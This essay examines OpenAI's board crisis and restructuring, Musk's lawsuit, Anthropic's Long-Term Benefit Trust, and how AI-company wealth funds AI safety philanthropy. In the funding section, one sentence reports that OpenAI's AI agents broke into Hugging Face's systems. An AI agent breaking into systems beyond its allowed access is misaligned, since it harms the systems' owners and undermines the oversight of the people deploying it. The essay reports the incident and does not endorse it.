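On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, another founder, from the board. Investors had no vote on either decision, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no seat on the board.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The four had complete legal control of OpenAI, but they needed its employees to do the work and Microsoft to supply the computers. If they had refused to reinstate him, they might have kept control of the nonprofit but lost most of the lab's staff.

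A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that petitioned California's attorney general in 2025 argued that the employees who backed Altman had been protecting their financial stakes. Many of them were expecting to sell shares at the time, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In its letter, OpenAI called the accusation outrageous and said there was no reason to question the employees' sincerity. Their support for Altman doesn't reveal their motives, because they would have threatened to leave whether they thought he was best for the mission or wanted the share sale to go ahead. But employees with shares stood to lose money if they sided with the board.

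### What the attorneys general required

Investors also obtained the next change without a vote, because a company that needs to keep raising money has to listen to them, whatever its charter says. According to OpenAI's letter, many had declined to invest because the capped structure did not offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest made their money conditional on OpenAI changing the structure promptly.

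In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have held shares and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, an exchange of old claims on the business for new ones, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The recapitalisation also removed the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about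 27%, while current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out what OpenAI promised in return for the two states' agreement not to object:

- The foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them.
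- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

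If OpenAI breaks its agreement with California, the state can sue it in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent. Donors never had nearly this much power to enforce OpenAI's commitments. The agreement also requires more of OpenAI than the law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors could weigh a safety test against its cost to shareholders.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group of critics that includes a former employee, calls the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal. But it points out that the foundation's and the company's boards have almost the same members. Seven of the foundation's eight directors also joined the company's board, and a second director is due to serve only on the foundation's board within a year. Replacing the company's board would therefore require most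 of the foundation's directors to remove themselves from it.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because nobody had ever seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is arguably an exception, but the board had to reverse it within days, so it does not make the nonprofit's control look any stronger.

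Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With 26% of the shares, the foundation cannot block such a vote alone, but the others would need the support of about 90% of the remaining shares. That threshold would fall to about 78% if the company issued enough new shares to reduce the foundation's stake to 15%. The foundation would still choose the replacement for any director they removed.

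The rule that OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission covers safety and security, which is a narrower scope than the mission itself. It doesn't cover lobbying, for instance, so the directors could weigh shareholders' interests when deciding whether to oppose a law that would make every developer's models safer.

### Could a regulator notice a change of purpose?

Regulators can see a change of form, such as a new charter or a sale of the company, much more easily than a gradual change of purpose. If OpenAI spent a little less on safety tests each year, it would not have to give California 21 days' notice. State officials could ask about the cuts, because senior staff have to be available to meet them every quarter, but the officials would depend heavily on what the staff told them.

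The original review had the same weakness. According to California's memorandum, the attorney general relied solely on information and statements from OpenAI. Delaware hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to check the deal. But the legal scholars Hwang and Lund observe in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) that, in general, state attorneys general have neither the resources nor the incentives to watch nonprofits carefully.

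A regulator's goals may also differ from those of the people it represents. Under Delaware law, the attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. But OpenAI's first promise in its memorandum with California is to keep its headquarters there, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue, though most of humanity has no stake in which state gets them.

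Hwang and Lund describe how local opposition stopped the sale of the chocolate maker Hershey in 2002. A trust that controls the company for the benefit of a school for low-income children had negotiated a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, which would have given shareholders 42% more than the market price. But people in Hershey's home town protested, the state attorney general intervened, and the trust abandoned the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later argued that the intervention had reduced both shareholder value and social welfare. The case shows that an attorney general can stop a charity from selling its company, and may do so for reasons that have more to do with local voters than with the charity's purpose.

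### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it, left its board in 2018 and later started the rival company xAI. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and OpenAI had broken a commitment to keep the lab a nonprofit. California's attorney general refused his request for permission to sue on the state's behalf.

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the foundation up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI denied having promised to remain a nonprofit. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given the money without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

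The court never had to decide that question. After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reported that she said there was so much evidence for the finding that she was ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk's lawyer told reporters he was preparing an appeal, and a separate claim under competition law remained open, according to SFist (2026).

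The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that the verdict therefore did not establish whether donors to a nonprofit AI lab can challenge its conversion. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, similarly points out that a ruling on a time limit does not decide whether the complaint is right.

Time limits on lawsuits are awkward for donors when a nonprofit changes in stages. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary openly in 2019, but donors could not know whether it would pay for the mission or gradually replace it. Donors who sued at once would have had little harm to show, since the nonprofit was still in control and profits were capped. If they waited until the caps were gone, they might have been too late to sue.

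Few donors could afford such a case anyway. Musk could, but he also stood to gain if a competitor had to dismantle its business. Enforcement by donors may often depend on people like him, whose reasons for suing have little to do with the charity's beneficiaries.

### What the foundation gained and gave up

After the restructuring, the foundation was the country's largest charity by estimated assets, according to a *New York Times* report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. It had begun that year with about $14 million on hand. By the time of Musk's trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which would make a 26% stake worth about $220 billion.

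Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defends the deal in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He argues that the company's success will now pay for the foundation's charitable work, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to reducing the risks of AI. The nonprofit now has shares it can sell or borrow against, whereas before the restructuring it might have waited many years for any profits above the caps.

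But the rise from $14 million to $167 billion exaggerates the gain, because the smaller figure leaves out the nonprofit's old claim on future profits. Suppose the caps had entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion of profits and the nonprofit to everything after that. If profits totalled $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, but would receive $130 billion with a 26% share. If they totalled $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old terms, but would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if profits totalled about $1.35 trillion.

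The caps are not public, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had owned most of the company's expected profits and gave up a large part of them. That holds if investors expected enormous profits, but not if they thought returns would probably stay below the caps. The public certainly lost a kind of insurance, because the old terms paid the nonprofit most if AGI made OpenAI extremely profitable, when many people might also have lost their jobs to it.

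The foundation can recover some of this through a warrant, a right to receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. Since the payment depends on the price at the end of that period, the greater danger may be that the warrant encourages the foundation to gamble. For example, the warrant pays nothing under a cautious plan that is certain to raise the price eightfold. A risky plan with equal chances of leaving the price unchanged or raising it fifteenfold has the same average result, but the warrant pays half the time.

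Even the ordinary shares give the foundation a reason to want profits. If skipping some tests added $100 million to OpenAI's value, the foundation's stake would gain about $26 million. Its directors cannot keep that money, but they could spend it on curing diseases, and a director might believe that the cures would do more good than the tests. The directors of a charity that owns part of a business can therefore be tempted to take risks even if none of them is greedy.

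OpenAI almost certainly could not have built frontier models without investors, as defenders of the restructuring say, but it is much less clear whether building them made people safer. OpenAI argues that companies with no charitable mission would otherwise have led the field, and its letter names xAI, Meta and Google as rivals with far more money. But the success of ChatGPT encouraged those rivals to spend more and move faster. OpenAI needed the money mainly for models that it sells to customers, which are private goods. Donors and governments have funded a good deal of safety research and evaluation without investors' capital.

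### Do nonprofits deserve more trust?

OpenAI's history fits Hansmann's theory poorly, but scholars doubted his account of contract failure long before OpenAI existed. Ira Ellman argued in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) that Hansmann was wrong to treat donors as a kind of customer. Donors pay for something that other people will receive, so they need protection against a supplier who fails to deliver it. Customers have a different problem and need a different kind of organisation.

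Ellman's distinction explains a good deal about OpenAI, whose money once came from donors and now comes from investors and customers. People who donated in 2016 wanted AGI to benefit humanity, while ChatGPT subscribers want good answers and can see whether they get them. Suppose that testing whether a model helps people make weapons adds $1 a month to the subscription price. Many customers would switch to a cheaper chatbot, since most of the people the tests protect are strangers to them. The people who pay OpenAI no longer want the same thing as the people it exists to benefit, and a theory about protecting those who pay doesn't explain who will protect everyone else.

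*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and denies that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy. It argues that Hansmann should not have compared how much a nonprofit manager and a business owner would each gain from cheating. Both want more income or leisure, and low-quality work takes less effort and costs less, so both will cheat. Buyers can see the price but not the quality, so the price falls until only the worst quality is worth supplying.

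The article also does not accept nonprofit status as a sign of good intentions. A signal works only if honest people give up less to send it than dishonest people do, but an untrustworthy, inefficient supplier gives up even less than an honest one by becoming a nonprofit. OpenAI's early years fit this argument. Founders who secretly hoped to get rich would have lost little by choosing the nonprofit form in 2015, because the lab had no profits to distribute and could add a for-profit subsidiary later. This is not evidence that OpenAI's founders had such hopes, but their choice of legal form could not have ruled that out.

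But the claim that both kinds of manager will cheat seems too strong. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves $10 million and also saves the person in charge some work, a benefit worth $1 million to them. A business owner gains $11 million by skipping it, while a nonprofit manager gains only $1 million. If guilt and the risk of exposure deter each of them as much as a $5 million loss would, the owner will skip the test and the manager won't. So the size of the temptation matters as long as something holds people back. On this view, the nonprofit form gave some protection at OpenAI until 2019, and employees' stakes then gradually removed it.

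*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* adds that buyers need nonprofits less when they can learn about quality in other ways. If so, OpenAI's outside assessors could give people more reason to trust it than its foundation does.

Hwang and Lund have a more favourable view of nonprofits, but they also think contract failure is only part of the explanation. They study what Hansmann called commercial nonprofits, and foundations that control ordinary companies such as Carlsberg, IKEA and Mahle. Customers can judge these companies' beer, furniture and car parts for themselves. Many such companies thrive, although in theory they should do badly because no shareholders have enough control to stop managers from wasting money.

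Their explanation is that a sincere purpose can partly fill the role of shareholders. It guides managers' decisions, makes employees care about more than their pay, and lets staff and others object when the organisation strays from it. People find a purpose more convincing if the organisation visibly gives up profits for it.

OpenAI partly fits this theory. Former employees told the court in Musk's case that the nonprofit's control had been critical to attracting and keeping staff. But when employees acted together in 2023, they defended the chief executive against the board, whose job was to protect the nonprofit's purpose. Both sides could claim to be serving the mission, since "benefits all of humanity" is vague enough to support either. OpenAI has also removed the caps on profits, which were its clearest sacrifice, so the theory implies that people now have less reason to believe in its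 purpose.

Hwang and Lund are also explaining a different kind of success, in which a company makes profits, lasts, sells good products or treats its workers well. Carlsberg's foundation can be an excellent owner by those standards, because a brewery's customers bear most of the consequences of bad beer. An AI company could meet all of them just as well and still expose people who never use its products to serious risks.

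### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a for-profit company with a stated public benefit. It never relied on the nondistribution constraint, so its investors and employees can receive profits without a cap. It tries to earn trust by limiting shareholders' control over who sits on its board.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects directors to Anthropic's board. Hwang and Lund write that its trustees are independent, have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, and have a duty to advance the company's purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would choose their own successors. The number of directors they could elect would grow in stages to a majority of the board.

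Anthropic's trustees therefore have a smaller financial conflict than OpenAI's foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company it oversees. If Anthropic delays a profitable model, the trust loses no money. But the foundation's safety committee can halt a release directly, while the trust's main power is to appoint directors. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the company might release the model before they succeeded.

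The public also has less to enforce at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which made written promises to two attorneys general. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who described Anthropic's trust in 2023, wrote that the company itself could enforce the trust's terms, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough. The trust is supposed to limit the influence of these same people.

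Anthropic's employees also own shares and could leave if they disliked a decision, as OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the design was flawed. Shareholders would be most tempted to use this power if the trust's directors held back a very profitable model, which is when the public would most need the trust to keep its powers.

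## Safety philanthropy funded by AI company shares

Shares in AI companies have made many founders, employees and early investors rich, and some of them plan to give most of that wealth away. Their donations could pay for much of the safety work that companies and governments leave undone. But most of the money is still in shares, and the largest pledges cover many causes besides AI safety.

### What donors have given, own and promised

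Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient funds, guesses that all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion.

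The OpenAI Foundation has far larger assets, since its stake in OpenAI is worth about $220 billion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the stake at $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. The foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to reducing AI's risks. It has also announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism, after a first $50 million in 2025 (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

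Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. Anthropic went public in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, so 5% would be worth about $75 billion. The company says its safety research will stay in-house because that research has commercial as well as public value. The fund is for other kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups. Anthropic's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

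The fund could grow faster than Anthropic. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may add 2% of the shares. If the baseline were $2 trillion, the fund would start with 5% of the shares, worth $100 billion. At $3 trillion it could hold 7%, worth $210 billion, so a 50% rise in Anthropic's value could more than double the fund.

Anthropic will own the fund outright as a limited liability company, which lets it switch between forms of giving. The nondistribution constraint does not automatically apply to such a company, so the public will depend on the rules that Anthropic writes for the fund.

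Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If each owns about 1.8% of the company, as Forbes estimated before the listing, the pledges are worth roughly $150 billion. About half of the other employees take part in a donation-matching programme. Under the terms for early hires, Anthropic added three dollars for every dollar they gave.

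| Donor | Amount | What the figure measures | Share for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Over $400 million | Grants | All |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Planned grants | All |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $220 billion | Value of its shares | Not fixed |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Commitment | Part, with the rest for health |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 and 2026 | $100 million | Grants to community groups | Little or none |
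| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion | Shares promised, if stockholders approve | Not fixed |
| Anthropic's founders | About $150 billion | Pledges | Not fixed |

The amounts in this column don't add up to a meaningful total. The $25 billion will presumably come out of the $220 billion, and a grant pays for research now, while it may be decades before a pledge does.

### Forecasts of future giving

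Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that this figure is a model projection that assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Nan Ransohoff, cited by 80,000 Hours, forecasts $37 billion to $100 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation. Both forecasts cover giving to all causes, not only AI safety.

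Even the low end of these forecasts requires donors to spend quickly. When Berger spoke in September, Anthropic had not announced its fund. The OpenAI Foundation's shares and the founders' pledges come to about $370 billion, so $40 billion a year would be nearly 11% of the total. American law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% a year. Gifts from other employees and investors would help, as would rising share prices, but a forecast that relies on rising prices could be badly wrong if they fall.

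Donated money may also sit for a long time before it funds any work. An Anthropic employee can put shares into a donor-advised fund, take the tax deduction at once and choose the charities years later.

If 5% of $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient planned to spend in 2026. Neither forecast establishes that 5% would go to safety. 80,000 Hours notes that hundreds of people at the two companies care about AI safety. But they may also care about poverty, disease and animal welfare.

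### When the donor owns the company

In Weisbrod's theory, the unsatisfied citizens who fund nonprofits donate out of ordinary incomes, which don't rise when the good they want gets scarcer. But a donor with Anthropic shares gets richer as the company's models become more capable and sell better. More capable models may also need more checking, so the donor can have more to give when there is more safety work to do.

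Holding AI company shares also gives a safety donor a reason to dislike some research results. Kevin Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, claims that Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares to Good Ventures, where they rose from $500 million early in 2025 to more than $7.7 billion. If he is right about the amount, a finding that cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would cost Good Ventures $770 million, nearly twice what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

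Moving shares to a foundation removes the donor's personal interest, since Moskovitz can't spend the gains on himself. But the foundation still has less to give if the share price falls, much like OpenAI's foundation. Bass's stronger claim, that METR is in effect on Anthropic's payroll, doesn't follow, because Anthropic does not decide what its shareholders' charities fund, and METR has criticised the company in public.

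The conflict can also work in the other direction. Stan reports that Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant and was one of two organisations that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A funder with a large stake in Anthropic would lose little from a damaging report about OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and might gain. Redwood's independence from OpenAI is therefore more credible than its independence from Anthropic would be.

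### If AI shares fell by 80%

Suppose a foundation has $9 billion in AI shares and $1 billion in other assets, and gives away 10% of the total each year, or $1 billion. If the AI shares fall by 80%, to $1.8 billion, the foundation will have $2.8 billion left and its annual giving will drop to $280 million.

This would matter less if the need for safety work fell too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked roughly six people in the field about such a crash. One thought the chance of an 80% fall within two years was "not that low", and reported that Claude had put it at 10%. Another suggested that a crash might not be a big problem, because money would then be worth much less to AI safety.

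That depends on what caused the crash. If AI progress stalled, dangerous abilities would arrive later and safety researchers would have more time. Their pay would probably fall as well, because AI companies would hire less. If pay and other costs halved, $280 million would buy as much research as $560 million had before. The foundation would then support 44% less work instead of 72% less.

But shares could also collapse while AI kept improving. Cheap open-weight models might become as good as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which would destroy the companies' profits and give more people the same abilities. Chen mentions that the government might shut down Anthropic and favour a rival. A serious accident could frighten investors just as the public most wanted safety research. In these cases the foundation would lose 72% of its budget while the need for its grants stayed the same or grew.

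The foundation could protect itself by selling two-thirds of its AI shares now. It would then have $7.6 billion after the crash instead of $2.8 billion. But if AI shares doubled, it would have $13 billion instead of $19 billion, and a boom may be when safety work is most valuable. A sensible foundation might therefore keep some AI shares and hold enough cash and bonds to honour several years of grants. Other companies' shares might give less protection than the example suggests. One of the people Chen consulted said some Anthropic employees think an AI slowdown would drag down the whole economy.

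Chen suspects that other large funders, such as the investor Jaan Tallinn, also depend heavily on AI. Several funders do not make an evaluator's income much safer if they all own the same shares.

### Salamon's four voluntary failures

In *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, Salamon and Toepler (2015) name four weaknesses that Lester Salamon thought were built into charity: insufficiency, particularism, paternalism and amateurism. They argue that government is strong where charity is weak. For example, government can tax people who would otherwise free ride.

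Insufficiency means that charity cannot raise enough money, or cannot raise it reliably. AI safety clearly had too little money in 2017, but reliability now seems the greater problem. In 2022 the Future Fund, which relied on the fortunes of the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a major funder of AI safety within months. It stopped funding work when FTX collapsed that November, after some people had changed careers because of the fund. Anthropic's business is very different from FTX's, but its shares could also lose most of their value before donors sell them.

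Particularism is a tendency to favour some groups, places or problems and neglect others. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, so work it avoids can easily go unfunded. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund. Some other research doesn't get done because nobody at Coefficient has time to learn about it. A comment on *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* says one specialist there funded dozens of projects in interpretability and theory, many by people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The commenter thinks Coefficient is probably neglecting other areas of similar size until it can hire someone to take them on.

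Other funders have filled some of these gaps. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Political campaigning is harder to fund because American law forbids private foundations from paying for election campaigns and severely restricts their spending on lobbying. Anthropic says its fund will not use its shares for either, so people who want a law giving evaluators access to models must find other donors.

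Salamon uses "paternalism" to mean that people receive help as a privilege rather than a right. Someone who fears an AI disaster can vote against a minister who neglects the danger but has no vote over a foundation. The donors may also see the danger much as the companies do. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, has grown too close to AI companies. Several of Anthropic's founders have close ties to the movement.

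*ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the same worry, argues that Anthropic employees' combined giving could tilt in the company's favor even if they don't all agree, because they share friends, information, advisers and a financial interest in the company. The essay concedes that some of them may fund critics of Anthropic, and that growing government funding would counteract any tilt. The best test will be how much money goes to groups that want to slow Anthropic down. Very little would support the essay's argument, although donors might sincerely believe that slowing Anthropic would help its less careful rivals.

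Salamon used "amateurism" to mean a reliance on volunteers without professional training. AI safety grantmakers are mostly paid staff, but their methods are not very formal. 80,000 Hours says these grantmakers mainly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Coefficient aims for each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It is hard to check whether a grant to a malaria charity meets that target, and nearly impossible for research meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

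In November 2026, Young worried in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field was returning to the "freewheeling" grants of 2022. Julian Hazell, who has made grants at two funders, says AI safety grantmakers already investigate less thoroughly than they did a year ago. But more caution would have a drawback, because a researcher who waits six months for an answer may take another job.

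### Would more donors help?

Anthropic's listing has given thousands of employees shares that they can eventually sell, so AI safety may soon have many midsize donors instead of just a few very large ones. Applicants rejected by Good Ventures would then have more donors to ask. But these donors' wealth would mostly be in the same company, so they would vary more in their opinions than in where their money comes from.

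Donors on the website Lightcone Commons can use independent evaluators to choose grants and split the cost of a project with others who want to fund it. This resembles the bargain between taxpayers six and seven, but donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. The site therefore makes the bargain easier to reach without binding anyone to it.

Defenders of Anthropic's founders can point out that they cared about charity before they had money. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car ride discussing which charities could do the most good. Amodei wrote about his own donations in 2010, more than a decade before Anthropic existed. This makes it less likely that the pledges were made only for publicity.

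A pledge also reduces what the founders gain personally from a higher share price. If skipping a safety test added $1 billion to Anthropic's value, a founder with 1.8% would gain $18 million, but would keep only $3.6 million after giving away 80%. The other $14.4 million would go to causes the founder believes in, so the founder could still have a strong reason to want the higher price. An early pledge also doesn't settle which causes get the money or when.

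### Why more money may not buy much more research

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (March 2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world were working as AI safety grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, also argued that there were too few grantmakers in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written under the name lukeprog (2026). He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

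Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Grantmakers now spend much of their time designing new organisations and recruiting people to run them. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on problems "that no one owns". Coefficient closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could do more of this work.

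The writer Scott Alexander found the shortage of grantmakers puzzling. He sometimes evaluates grants for a smaller funder, which hires people for a month or two to give away millions of dollars. He named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation might want money from other funders, have received a grant recently, be waiting for Coefficient to review it, or have good plans that fall short of Coefficient's standard. Only the wait for a review clearly reflects a shortage of grantmakers. Organisations that want other funders, or whose plans fall just below Coefficient's standard, would benefit from more donors.

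Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and that there were 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. He expected that one grantmaker could handle more. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that this ratio leaves out everyone who might join the field if somebody recruited and paid them. Abramovitch also argued that if there is more money than good projects, some grantmakers might do more good by running a project themselves, and this point is harder to answer.

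If AI safety received $2 billion a year, 20 to 67 grantmakers could distribute it if each handled $30 million to $100 million, and the field could probably find that many within a few years. The money would also pay for 4,000 people at $500,000 each, including overheads, which is almost three times Abramovitch's estimate of the size of the whole field. Training that many good researchers would take much longer than finding the grantmakers.

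If skilled people are scarce, employers will spend much of the new money on outbidding each other. For example, 1,000 researchers at $300,000 each cost $300 million. If the budget doubles to $600 million but only 200 more people are good enough to hire, employers may bid pay up to $500,000 each, and donors would be spending twice as much for 20% more researchers. Training programmes avoid some of this waste because they increase the number of people worth hiring.

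Applications are also uneven in quality. A single call can bring in 500, according to 80,000 Hours, but grantmakers do not expect to want to fund most of them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, set aside about $40 million for five months of grants in 2025 through *A Call for AI Safety Research* and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. This suggests that a shortage of good proposals was at least as likely to limit its grants as a shortage of money.

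Grants can still make a difference when they arrive quickly. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient gave them money to start an organisation, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. Brewer is describing her own employer's success, but the researchers' other offers make her account fairly believable.

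Donors can buy computing power more easily than experience, at least for research on open-weight models. For example, Thinking Machines Lab suggests trying to train a model to get better at finding and repairing security flaws without getting much better at exploiting them. Researchers could attempt this with rented chips and a model that anyone can download, but access to unreleased models depends on their developers. Anthropic's founders could do more to provide that access as managers than as donors, because they can let evaluators test Anthropic's models without donating anything.

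Some evaluators would have to turn down the new money anyway. METR's rules, for example, exclude gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff. These evaluators will still need public money or donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere.
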